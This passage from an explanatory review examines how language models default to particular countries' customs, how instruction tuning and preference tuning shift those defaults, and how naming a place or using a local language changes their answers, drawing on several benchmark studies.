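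*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) reports that models that reason correctly about customs in formal written Arabic often fail to do so when the same kind of conversation is in a country's dialect.

### A language on both sides of a border

Bengali is the main language of Bangladesh and of the Indian state of West Bengal. For *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate 60 English maths problems and adapt them to pupils' culture. The prompt for Bengali told the model that it was a teacher in India. The Bengali versions mentioned a currency 101 times, and 77 of those mentions were of the taka, the currency of Bangladesh. The Hindi versions, also for pupils in India, used rupees every time.

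If the count is right, the pupils' language had more influence than the country stated in the prompt. But the count may be too high, because Bengali speakers in India also call the rupee *taka*, and the Bengali text on Indian banknotes uses that word. The two annotators did not know Bengali and relied partly on Google Translate and on colleagues, so some of the 77 cases may be ordinary Indian usage. Checking whether the problems used the rupee sign or the taka sign would help to distinguish such usage from mistakes. One clearer mistake was a Bengali version that replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh.

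### How finely to divide

Dividing a language or country into smaller groups improves a model's answers only if the groups' conventions differ and the model can tell which group the user belongs to.

Suppose a country has two equally large regions. In the north, 90% of dinner guests bring fruit and 10% bring sweets. In the south, 40% bring fruit and 60% bring sweets. A model that always answers "fruit" matches what 65% of people would answer. A model that gives each region's most common answer raises this to 75% if it identifies every user's region correctly. Among users whose region it gets wrong, the figure drops to 25%. The model has to identify the region correctly more than 80% of the time for regional answers to do better than the national one.

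That is a demanding standard, roughly what the best models in Miao and colleagues' tests achieved in identifying a user's country after one cue. Regions are probably harder to tell apart than countries because they often share shops, spellings and a currency. If 60% of southerners also brought fruit, dividing the country by region would not change any answers.

Customs also depend on religion, caste, class, age and whether people live in a city or a village, and these factors interact. Most Brahmins in India are vegetarian, but eating meat is accepted among those in West Bengal and Kashmir, so knowing only a guest's caste or only their region isn't enough to decide what to serve. In the YouGov poll on unexpected guests, answers varied more by age than by region.

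Combining such categories produces too many groups to study. India's 36 states and territories, six religious groups, three age bands and a city-village split would make 1,296 groups. Five people in each, as in INDICA, would mean 6,480 participants. With INDICA's pay rate and number of questions, that would cost roughly $0.7 million to $2.4 million, which a large AI company could afford. Finding the right people would be harder, and five answers per group would still be too few to distinguish a custom from chance. Adding caste or class would multiply the number of groups again. Borrowing answers from similar groups, as pollsters do, could erase the differences the groups were meant to capture.

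In *Crossing Borders Without Crossing Boundaries*, Capdevila, Villa Turek and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies should replace neutral Spanish with at least five written variants. Their strategy paper is about attracting users and does not test whether users prefer the variants. It also shows that dialect boundaries are hard to draw, because linguists have grouped Spanish dialects by pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary without agreeing on one map. The word *chapa* can mean a lock or a police officer within Ecuador alone, and in Peru it means a bottle cap or a nickname, depending on the region.

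A more specific label can also bring in stereotypes. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) reports scores that a model assigned to people from different parts of China. People from Shanghai got 4.5 for intelligence and 3.0 for friendliness, while people from Inner Mongolia got 2.9 and 4.2. If a model is given a user's province so that it can recommend the right gift, such associations could also affect its other answers.

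Even a correct label gives little information about an individual. In the translated maths problems, the models kept reusing a small set of local names. The entropy of the names, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is, fell by an average of 2.64 bits, which is equivalent to shrinking a pool of equally common names to about a sixth of its size. Pupils got names from roughly the right culture, but with much less variety than in the English originals.

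These difficulties are the main argument for answering at the level of the country. Governments set many of the rules that people ask about, such as whether car windows may be tinted. Users can easily name their country, and a service can often infer it from their settings. When two Indian regions both had an answer, the answers matched more often than not, so a custom from one region will often be right in another. Models also have much room to improve at the country level. Those that Eriksson and colleagues tested understated the differences between countries and were somewhat less accurate about less developed ones.

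The argument against treating a country as a single locale is that countries are arbitrary units that vary enormously in size. Bihar has more than 100 million people but would not count as a separate locale in LocQA, while a country with a million native speakers would. If a model's answers for a country usually follow the customs of the same region, people with different customs elsewhere in the country will usually get the wrong answer. An average accuracy for the whole country would not reveal this.

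The size of the group a model should consider depends on how widely people agree on the custom in question, and it cannot infer that from geography alone. The country is normally enough for an emergency number. The choice of an auspicious fabric may depend on the region, and customs about marriage within a village differ even within a region.

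## How instruction training changes the default

A base model learns how much weight to give each group from its original training text. Instruction tuning uses a much smaller set of examples and ratings, but it can change which country the model assumes, even if the new material contains nothing about that country's customs.

Instruction training usually has two main steps. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model on prompts paired with example answers. In *preference tuning*, they train it on judgments by people or another model about which answers are better. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems, where software can check the answers.

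### Training on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow or widen a model's answers, depending on the examples. It works like the original training, except that the model learns to predict the example answers. Suppose many of the examples are about dinner invitations, and 90% of these recommend wine and 10% flowers. With enough training, the model will approach those proportions, and "fruit", which started at 5%, will almost disappear. If every example listed all three customs, the model would learn to list all three.

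Most everyday conventions never come up in the training examples. But if the example answers on other subjects regularly use dollars and mention Thanksgiving, the model may learn to write like an American in general, which would make it more likely to assume American customs when it answers questions about dinner too.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how the variety of a model's answers changes at each step of post-training. They used Olmo 3, an open model whose developer publishes the intermediate versions and the training data. For each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, they generated 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained.

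| Version of Olmo 3 | After example answers | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | step skipped | step skipped | 93% |

The example answers for Think came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while those for Instruct came from more sources, including several versions of GPT. The developers trained Instruct from the Think version that had already lost 62% of its variety, and the broader examples restored a median of 40% of the loss. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow answers, and can raise or lower a model's variety towards a target.

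Some of the variety Olmo lost came from wrong answers. On one set of programming exercises, the drop was only 38% as large when the researchers compared only correct answers. But Think lost 78% of its variety on prompts about contested values, where several answers can be reasonable. None of the tasks was about everyday customs.

Earlier work had found that training on example answers can benefit some groups more than others. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training. In one test, a model read a conversation from a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. The Mistral base model was right about 8% of the time, whether the players were American, Indian or Nigerian. After one round of supervised fine-tuning, its accuracy rose by 29 percentage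 points for American players, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Preference tuning changed these results much less.

### Training on ratings

In the classic form of preference tuning, raters compare answers, and developers train a reward model to predict the raters' judgments. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher predicted ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. Without the penalty, the assistant could start producing strange text that scores well. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), is meant to achieve the same result without a separate reward model.

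Raters may prefer answers that sound familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They cite research in psychology showing that people tend to like text more, and to believe it more readily, when it is familiar and easy to process. Their formula for the reward has a term for this:

reward = quality + α × log(old probability)

The old probability is the one that the base model gave the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical the answer is. The number α is the weight that raters put on familiarity. Preference tuning looks for the probabilities that maximise

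average reward − β × distance from the earlier model

where β is the strength of the penalty. The solution, for a standard measure of distance, is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Putting the first formula into this one turns the familiarity term into e^(α × log(old probability) / β), which equals the old probability raised to the power α/β. Multiplying by the old probability already in the formula adds 1 to the power:

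new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality / β)

When all the answers are equally good, the last factor cancels out and only the power remains. If α is above zero, the power is above 1, so likely answers gain probability and unlikely ones lose it. The next table applies this to the dinner example with α = 0.5.

| Penalty β | Power | Wine | Flowers | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 1 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
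| 0.5 | 2 | 93% | 6.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 99.96% | 0.04% | under 0.00001% |

A power of 2 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5, but training builds it into the model, so it applies before the software adjusts anything. At a power of 3, a user would see "fruit" about once in 3,400 replies.

"Fruit" could still match "wine" if raters judged it to be better, but the familiarity term makes this harder. With β at 0.25, "fruit" would need a quality advantage of about 0.7 if raters had no typicality bias, and about 2.0 if α were 0.5.

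*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the answer with the higher base-model probability more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's.

This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but the figures can't be used directly in the formula to predict how strongly a real model will favour wine. The estimates used log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Raters may also have preferred some answers for good reasons that a correctness score would miss, such as clearer writing.

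The equal-quality condition may not hold for customs either. A rater from A may treat "fruit" as a mistake rather than as unfamiliar, which lowers its quality score instead of adding to α. Preference tuning can then exaggerate a modest majority. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of raters disagree, the trained model gives the majority's choice far more often than the size of the majority justifies.

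For example, suppose a model starts out equally likely to answer "wine" or "fruit", and 60% of raters prefer "wine" while 40% prefer "fruit". The usual reward formula turns this preference into odds of 1.5 to 1, and training raises those odds to the power 1/β. The trained model then answers "wine" 84% of the time if β is 0.25, and 98% of the time if β is 0.1.

Raters' preferences do not always appear in the final model, however. Ryan and colleagues examined the reward model used to train an assistant called Starling. On 554 questions about countries from Reddit, the reward model gave 99.4% of other countries a lower average score than the United States, but Starling did not seem to pick up the same bias. On international opinion surveys, though, every tuned model they tested had moved closer to American answers relative to those from China, Jordan and Nigeria.

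Sharpening makes some answers rare but doesn't necessarily remove them. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers, each with a probability, instead of one. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and in one comparison it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues stopped Olmo 3 Think from writing out its reasoning, which recovered almost no variety.

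### Choosing a country as an example

The dinner example relies on a model's most likely country staying the same after tuning. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested which countries models choose in different languages and at different stages of training. Their test, CROQ, has 1,320 questions, such as "What traditional dances exist?", on 66 cultural topics. They generated the questions with GPT-5.1, checked them by hand and translated them into 24 languages, for a total of 31,680 prompts.

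Each prompt left the place open and ended with the instructions "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." Eight models answered every prompt. Another model then listed up to five places mentioned in each reply, and was right in 98% of the 264 cases the researchers checked.

Models mostly chose a country where the prompt's language is official. The table gives the share of references to such countries, then the number of times each model mentioned Japan or the United States when the prompt was in another country's language.

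| Model | Country where the language is official | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |

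Japan leads in five models and the United States in two, with a tie in Gemini. One passage in the paper puts Japan ahead in six models, but its counts show five. India, China and France follow well behind overall.

Japan's lead also depends on the language of the prompt. Of the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan leads in 11, including Chinese, Russian and Spanish, and the United States leads in the other 11, including Korean, Persian and Swahili. In English, the models mentioned Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times. The table includes those mentions of Japan but leaves out those of the United States, because English counts as an American language. Without the English prompts, Japan would still be ahead, by about 10,400 mentions to 9,500.

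Models referred more often to countries where the language is official when that language had little web text. Such countries made up 83% of references in Assamese, compared with 36% in Russian and 31% in English. The number of different countries mentioned rose with a language's share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.84). Part of this pattern comes from replies that named no place, which made up 31% of replies in Hausa.

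CROQ measures which country a model picks as an example, not which country it assumes without saying so. The variation across topics supports this reading. Japan was prominent in most topics, but the United States led in geography and economics, and Japan ranked third or fourth in politics and history.

### Before and after tuning

To find out when these preferences arise, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues put the English questions to eight base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the prompt included solved examples, two of which named a country. The researchers discarded replies that just copied those countries.

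Mentions of Japan rose in all eight pairs, from an average of 148 to 341. Mentions of the United States rose in four pairs and fell in four, while their average rose from 299 to 343. But the tuned models also answered more of the questions. Per 100 answered questions, mentions of Japan rose from about 14 to 26, while those of the United States fell from 28 to 26. Mentions of India, Mexico and Russia fell.

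Tuned models usually named more countries but relied more heavily on a few. The average number of different countries rose from 116 to 149, although it fell in the two larger Qwen models. Normalised entropy measures how evenly mentions are spread, from 0 when every mention is of one country to 1 when all countries are mentioned equally. Entropy fell in seven pairs, for example from 0.81 to 0.63 in Mistral, but rose slightly in Gemma-2-9B, from 0.70 to 0.71.

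Normalised entropy can fall just because a model mentions more countries. The usual method divides the entropy by the highest value possible for the number of countries mentioned, so adding a few rarely mentioned countries raises the divisor proportionally more than the entropy. If the researchers used this method, undoing the division shows that entropy rose for Gemma-2-27B as well, from about 4.9 to 5.3 bits. Mistral's entropy still clearly fell, from 5.3 to 4.6 bits. The evidence for concentration is therefore strong for most of the models but not for the Gemma family.

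The Olmo models show which training step changes the default, because their developer released a version from after supervised fine-tuning. Each cell gives mentions of Japan, then mentions of the United States.

| Model | Base | After example answers | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 64 / 97 | 130 / 520 | 163 / 566 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 61 / 216 | 361 / 390 | 221 / 368 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 35 / 186 | 395 / 212 | 478 / 171 |
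| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 35 / 186 | 453 / 213 | 386 / 289 |

In every model, the largest shift came with training on example answers. The later steps had no consistent effect on mentions of Japan, which rose in two models and fell in two. The Olmo 3 base model failed to answer 608 of the questions, which exaggerates the increase for Japan, but its mentions still rose from about 5 to 32 per 100 answers. Mentions of the United States fell from 26 to 17.

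The two Olmo 3 models are not independent evidence, since the Instruct version, listed here as Olmo-3-7B, started from the fine-tuned Think version. Other kinds of variety can keep shrinking after the country preferences have settled. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) had OLMo-2-7B answer 300 general and creative prompts ten times each at every stage. Their measure of variety, roughly how hard each answer was to predict from the others, fell at every step.

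### Longer lists and more American answers

Tuning had a different effect in LocQA, where the questions ask for facts and do not tell the model to choose a place. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. To help the base models answer in the right format, they showed both versions three solved questions whose answers don't depend on place, such as which ocean is the largest.

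In every model family, the tuned models had a higher US score than the untuned ones, meaning that American answers appeared more often than coincidence would explain. Larger models also scored higher than smaller ones, with or without tuning. But tuning generally reduced the imbalance between countries that share a language.

Mor-Lan and colleagues suggest that both changes happen because tuned models list more answers. In the earlier invented test, countries A, B and C had regional scores of 1.8, 0.8 and 0.4. If the model listed all three answers every time, each country would score 1. If it also added the American answer to each list, its US score would rise, even though the list would include the right answer for every user.

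Tuning increased the average number of valid answers per question in all the models. The larger this increase, the more the US score rose (correlation 0.95, p < 0.001). The correlation with the fall in regional imbalance was much weaker (0.47, p = 0.146), and with only about a dozen pairs of models, it could easily be due to chance. The data therefore support the explanation for the US score better than the one for regional balance.

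Even the strong correlation is partly a product of the measure. Making a list longer can raise the US score but never lower it, and other outside countries have no matching score.

Tuning can sharpen a model's choices and still produce longer lists, because sharpening acts on whole replies. If raters like replies that cover several countries, tuning can make a model give much the same list every time. CROQ's instruction to choose a place discourages such lists, so there the sharpening appears as repeated mentions of a few countries. Neither result shows that a tuned model is more likely than its base model to give only an American answer, which would be worse for most users than a list.

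### Why Japan?

The original training text gives Japan only a modest advantage. The eight base models mentioned Japan and India almost equally often, averaging 148 mentions for Japan and 146 for India. After tuning, the averages were 341 for Japan and 92 for India. Most of the gap therefore appeared during tuning, although the original text may have made Japan easy to reinforce.

The chat format does not seem to explain why the tuned models favour Japan and the United States. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave three tuned Olmo models the same prompt as the base models. The counts changed, especially in the smaller models, but the models still tended to favour these two countries.

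The example answers are the most likely source, because the largest shift came when the Olmo models trained on them. The favoured country also varies between models, as it would if their example answers differed. OLMo-2-7B moved towards the United States, while Olmo 3 moved towards Japan. The three Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mentioned China much more after tuning, with one going from 32 mentions to 310. In the other five pairs, mentions of China fell. But nobody seems to have counted the countries in the example answers or retrained a model without the ones about Japan, so the evidence is still indirect.

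A model may also acquire the preference by training on another model's answers. Olmo 3 Think was trained on answers from an Alibaba model and a DeepSeek model. In CROQ, newer models from both companies mentioned Japan at least twice as often as the United States. If the two older models also mentioned Japan more often, Olmo could have acquired the preference from their answers. This would explain how the preference spreads between developers but not how it began, and the researchers did not test this explanation.

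Typicality bias is a less likely explanation, because the shift in the Olmo models came before preference tuning. Raters could still have influenced the shift indirectly if the models that wrote the example answers had been through preference tuning.

Sharpening could put Japan ahead of the United States in total mentions, even though six of the eight base models mentioned the United States more and sharpening cannot reverse the two countries' order on any single question. Suppose that on 60 questions a base model chooses Japan 30% of the time and the United States 25%, and that on another 40 it chooses Japan 5% of the time and the United States 60%. It will mention the United States about 39 times and Japan 20 times. If tuning makes it always choose the likeliest country, Japan gets 60 mentions and the United States 40. Checking whether this happened would require the base models' probabilities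 for each question, which the published totals do not give.

Finally, Japan may be a popular example, as the earlier test about successful countries suggested. The models' choices in that test were less varied than people's. According to *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, 8% of people chose an African country, but only one of the six models ever did. Models also don't favour Asia in every task. When asked to name ten Olympic swimmers, people named a larger share of Asian swimmers than any model did.

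CROQ has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show how much of Japan's lead is specific to models. Asking people in several countries the same questions would help settle this. Olmo's training data is public, so researchers could also check whether its example answers mention Japan unusually often.

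## What naming the place repairs and what it costs

Pumpkins are mostly green in Japan and orange in English-speaking countries. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and the answer was "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, the answer was "green". The model could give the Japanese answer but did not do so until the question named Japan.

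The first question is an *implicit prompt*, which signals place only through its language. The second is an *explicit prompt*, which names the country, region or group. Veselovsky and colleagues call the difference in performance between the two kinds the explicit–implicit localization gap:

gap = accuracy in English with the country named − accuracy in the local language with no country named

### How large the gap is

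To measure the gap, the researchers wrote questions in English, Bengali, French, Russian and Turkish. Each had two possible answers, one American and the other from Bangladesh, France, Russia or Turkey. Some questions were about everyday life, such as one that asked for the most common alcoholic drink "around here" and offered rakı and whiskey. Others asked the model to guess the user's name or city. The explicit version of a question began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

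Across seven models, the gap was usually more than 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 points for Aya, a small model, in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. The average fell from 35 points in the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to 22 in the 27-billion version, and from 37 points in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 20 with 70 billion.

All seven models date from 2024, so these figures may not hold for current ones. The formula also compares prompts in different languages, because the explicit prompt is in English and the implicit one is not. Models are usually better at English, which could account for some of the gap, especially in Bengali. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. Declining to guess where a stranger lives is reasonable, so if the scoring counted refusals as errors,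 part of GPT-4o's gap is not a fault.

The next table shows how often the smaller Gemma 2 chose the answer that fitted the country. The researchers also wrote a version of the test with five options. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two options and 20% with five.

| Country | Two options, country not named | Two options, country named | Five options, country not named | Five options, country named |
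|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 88% | 42% | 86% |
| France | 60% | 90% | 23% | 86% |
| Russia | 55% | 86% | 29% | 91% |
| Turkey | 56% | 91% | 29% | 84% |
| United States | 60% | 90% | 22% | 85% |

When a question named no country, Gemma was often close to guessing, even when scored against the American answer. On five-option questions in English, it chose the American answer 22% of the time, compared with 85% when the question named the United States. Its errors on this test came more from not settling on any country than from preferring American answers.

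Multiple-choice questions may miss a default that appears in a model's written answers. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how well answers from Llama, Gemma and Qwen models matched documented norms in English-speaking countries and elsewhere. With no country named, the models' written answers matched the norms of English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. In multiple choice, the difference ranged from 11 points in favour of English-speaking countries to 1 point against them. Describing the values of the people involved barely reduced the difference in written answers, but adding the country's name cut it to 6 or 7 points.

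Even when a model picked the right norm for a named country in multiple choice, its written answer to the same question followed that norm only 65% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A model that scores well on a multiple-choice test of customs may therefore still give poor advice in conversation.

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that models could reproduce a country's gender patterns when researchers asked about them directly, but favoured men when writing media content in local languages. The shift towards men was largest in Hindi. Tests that only named the country in English understated the shift.

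### When a hint is enough

A user may not need to name the country. Veselovsky and colleagues also put one local word, such as "baguette" for France or "rickshaw" for Bangladesh, in front of an implicit prompt, and the gap shrank sharply in every model and language tested.

These words were very strong cues, however, and cues in real conversations are often weaker. For each country, the researchers used a dish, a currency, a city and an object. "Istanbul" comes close to naming Turkey, and it could also give away the answer to a question about the user's city if it were one of the options.

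Miao and colleagues used more natural cues in their test of measurement units, a dataset called CAPRI. It has 4,992 conversations with users from ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers prepared six versions of each conversation, all ending in a question about a picture:

- the final question alone
- a conversation with no cues
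- a conversation that stops after one cue, such as a name, a shop or the format of a phone number
- one that stops after two cues
- the whole conversation, with both cues
- the conversation without those cues, but with a statement such as "I am from France"

The models included Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL. Most were small, but this evidence is much newer than the test with rakı and whiskey. With no cues, the models gave a suitable unit 30% to 60% of the time, since guessing metric is right for most of the ten countries. When given cues, they recognised the user's country far more reliably than they adopted its units.

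The prompt had already told the models to adapt the answer to the user's cultural background, so the gap was not simply due to a missing instruction. Telling them to work out the background first closed most of the gap in the larger models, while ordinary reasoning without that step helped less.

Miao and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for words such as "so" and "therefore" that linked the user's country to a unit. The smallest Gemma 4 model made this link in 3% of cases, a medium-sized one in 37% and the largest in 93%. The search misses unstated links, but the trend suggests that small models often fail to combine two facts they have.

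People who took the chatbot's part in the same conversations gave a suitable unit in 91% of cases. They had all lived in the user's country for at least five years. When the researchers mixed in conversations with American users, the figure fell to 75%, so people evidently don't switch conventions automatically to suit a listener either.

A model can change its answer without adapting to the user's culture. Miao and colleagues also showed clocks at different hours to Gemini and asked whether it was morning, noon, afternoon, evening or night. Adding one cue moved the boundary between evening and night in the same direction for nine of the ten countries, so the model was not applying nine different customs.

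### A default that fits no single country

With no cues, the larger Qwen model guessed that the user was American 94% of the time, but like the other models, it preferred metric units and dollar prices. An answer in square metres and dollars would not match the conventions of any country in the study.

The model's usual words for times and quantities did not look especially American either. Miao and colleagues checked how often it changed its choice of a word such as "evening" or "some" after the user named a country. Its choice changed on 3.8% of the questions when the user was American and 1.5% when the user was Chinese. With only 132 questions per country, that difference is well within the margin of error, but a reliable difference would suggest that the model's usual choices were closer to those it makes for Chinese users.

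A default can combine conventions from several places, so the country a model names when asked to guess is a poor guide to the rest of its answers. Americans can therefore also benefit from naming their country, since they may otherwise get an oven temperature in Celsius.

### Whether the local language helps

The language of a conversation is a cue that users give without trying. In a small follow-up, Miao and colleagues translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese for users from South Korea, France and Brazil. The larger Qwen model easily identified the country, even when it saw only the final question. In English with no cues, it had given nearly all prices in dollars. In the translated conversations the share was much lower, but it was still 29% when the model saw only the final question and 5% after two further cues.

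Using a local language can also make a model less capable. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate a model's skill in a language from its access to knowledge about the place where people speak it. They gave about 80 models two sets of multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages. One set needed no local knowledge, while the other was about a particular country and came mostly from local exams and similar sources.

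The analysis treats the log-odds of a correct answer as the model's ability minus the question's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. The researchers assume that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty, so any difference between languages must come from ability. They then make three calculations:

- language skill = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions
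- local performance = the same difference, on questions about the country
- local knowledge advantage = local performance − language skill

The table shows average results for groups of languages, from those with the fewest resources, such as digital text, to those with the most. The last column can differ slightly from the other two because of rounding.

| Languages | Language skill | Local performance | Local knowledge advantage |
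|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right in English. At the averages for Telugu and Nepali, its score on equally difficult general questions would fall to 41% in the local language, but its score on questions about the country would fall only to 64%. Using the local language for questions about the country would still lower accuracy, but by much less than the model's weaker grasp of the language would predict.

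The local knowledge advantage was positive in 98% of model and language combinations. Local performance matters more to users, though, and it was better in the local language mainly for Chinese and French or when the model's developer came from the region. It was also better in the local language in most cases for the four leading commercial models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models lose little skill outside English, so their better access to local knowledge raises their scores.

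This helps explain why earlier results conflict. The 2024 models that Chhikara and colleagues tested on Indian village customs did no better in local languages, and often did worse. Their weakness in languages such as Assamese may have outweighed any better access to local knowledge. A stronger model might do better in local languages on the same cases.

The size of the knowledge advantage is less certain than its direction, because the general questions were translated from English, while most of the local ones were written in the local language. If questions lose clarity in translation, or if models were trained on some of the originals, each set would be easier in its original language. That would create an apparent advantage even if local knowledge were equally available in both languages.

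The questions about a country also named it in both languages, so Zhang and colleagues show how well models retrieve knowledge about a named place, not which place they assume when none is named. Results for exam questions about history or law may also differ from results for questions about greetings or gifts.

### Ritual politeness in Persian

A study of *taarof*, the Iranian custom of ritual politeness, tested social behaviour more directly. If an Iranian taxi driver says "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride, the passenger should insist on paying. An employee whose boss offers coffee should first decline.

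Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, wrote 450 scenes of this kind and had five models each play one of the people. Another model judged whether each reply followed the custom, and its verdicts matched human judgments on 94% of a sample. About 70% of the scenes called for taarof, and in the rest it was out of place, for example when a colleague offers everyone a traditional drink from home and declining would seem disrespectful.

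In English, with Iran named, the models responded appropriately in 34% to 42% of the scenes that called for taarof. Native Persian speakers did so in 81.8%, people who learned Persian as a heritage language in 60%, and non-Iranians in 42.3%. Each group had only 11 people, but the differences are large. The models scored 76% to 93% in scenes where directness was better, so they mostly treated directness as the norm in Iranian conversations.

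Removing the words "in Iran" made little difference to the three larger models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Llama 3 lost 11.7 points and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text, lost 4.5. Translating the scenes into Persian had a much larger effect. DeepSeek rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, while GPT-4o gained 33 points, Claude 25, Llama 13 and Dorna 11.

Here, prompting in Persian worked where naming Iran did not, the reverse of the pumpkin example. This may be because Persian text contains many conversations in which people practise taarof, while English text about Iran is more likely to describe it. A model could learn from the descriptions that taarof exists without learning when to insist on paying. Gohari Sadr and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that putting 12 solved examples in the prompt raised Llama's score in English from 37.2%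 to 57.6%, so the model had some relevant ability that naming Iran did not bring out.

An ordinary measure of politeness would not have revealed the problem. A standard classifier rated 84.5% of Llama's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Iranian expectations. Thanking the driver and accepting the free ride is polite in many countries, but it doesn't meet those expectations. All five models are now old, and newer ones could score much higher.

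### Some countries gain more than others

In surveys of values, naming a country has had very uneven effects. Luther and Brown told eight models to answer a 24-question survey as "an average person", and then as an average person from each of six countries. The survey produces scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and respect for hierarchy. They ran it 50 times for each combination and added up the differences between the model's six scores and the country's published ones. The table shows the average distance for the eight models; lower numbers mean a closer match.

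| Country | Country not named | Country named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 128 | 112 | −13% |
| India | 159 | 124 | −22% |
| Japan | 209 | 169 | −19% |
| China | 210 | 173 | −17% |
| Iran | 141 | 146 | +4% |
| France | 164 | 186 | +14% |

On average, naming France made the eight models less like French people, and all of them ended up closer to Americans than to the French. When GPT-4 was told to answer as an "average person from France", its distance from the French scores rose from 100 to 129 points, while its distance from the American scores fell from 195 to 96.

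The models differed just as much. Across the six countries, the total distance fell by about a quarter for DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Large and by only 4% for GPT-4.1. It rose by 38% for Llama 3.1.

The scoring exaggerates some of these shifts. Moving an average answer by one step on a five-point scale changes a dimension by 25 to 40 points, so a few small changes can look like a large cultural shift. Llama's scores suggest that it gave almost the same answers in all 50 runs, which makes its results particularly sensitive to such changes. The average for France also combines opposite changes, since the distance rose for five models and fell for GPT-5, Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.

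Naming the country looks more effective on other measures. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it moved every open model's answers in the study closer to the country's survey results, but a considerable gap remained.

The strongest results come from newer models. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on ten World Values Survey questions about 40 countries. They asked each model to estimate what share of the population would choose each answer, then placed the estimates and the real survey results on the same map of values. When the prompt named a country, the models generally placed it close to its position in the latest survey.

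The match may be better than for GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 partly because estimating how a population would answer is a different task from playing one average member of it. The two studies also used different questionnaires. But the newer models clearly had useful information about many countries and used it when the prompt named one.

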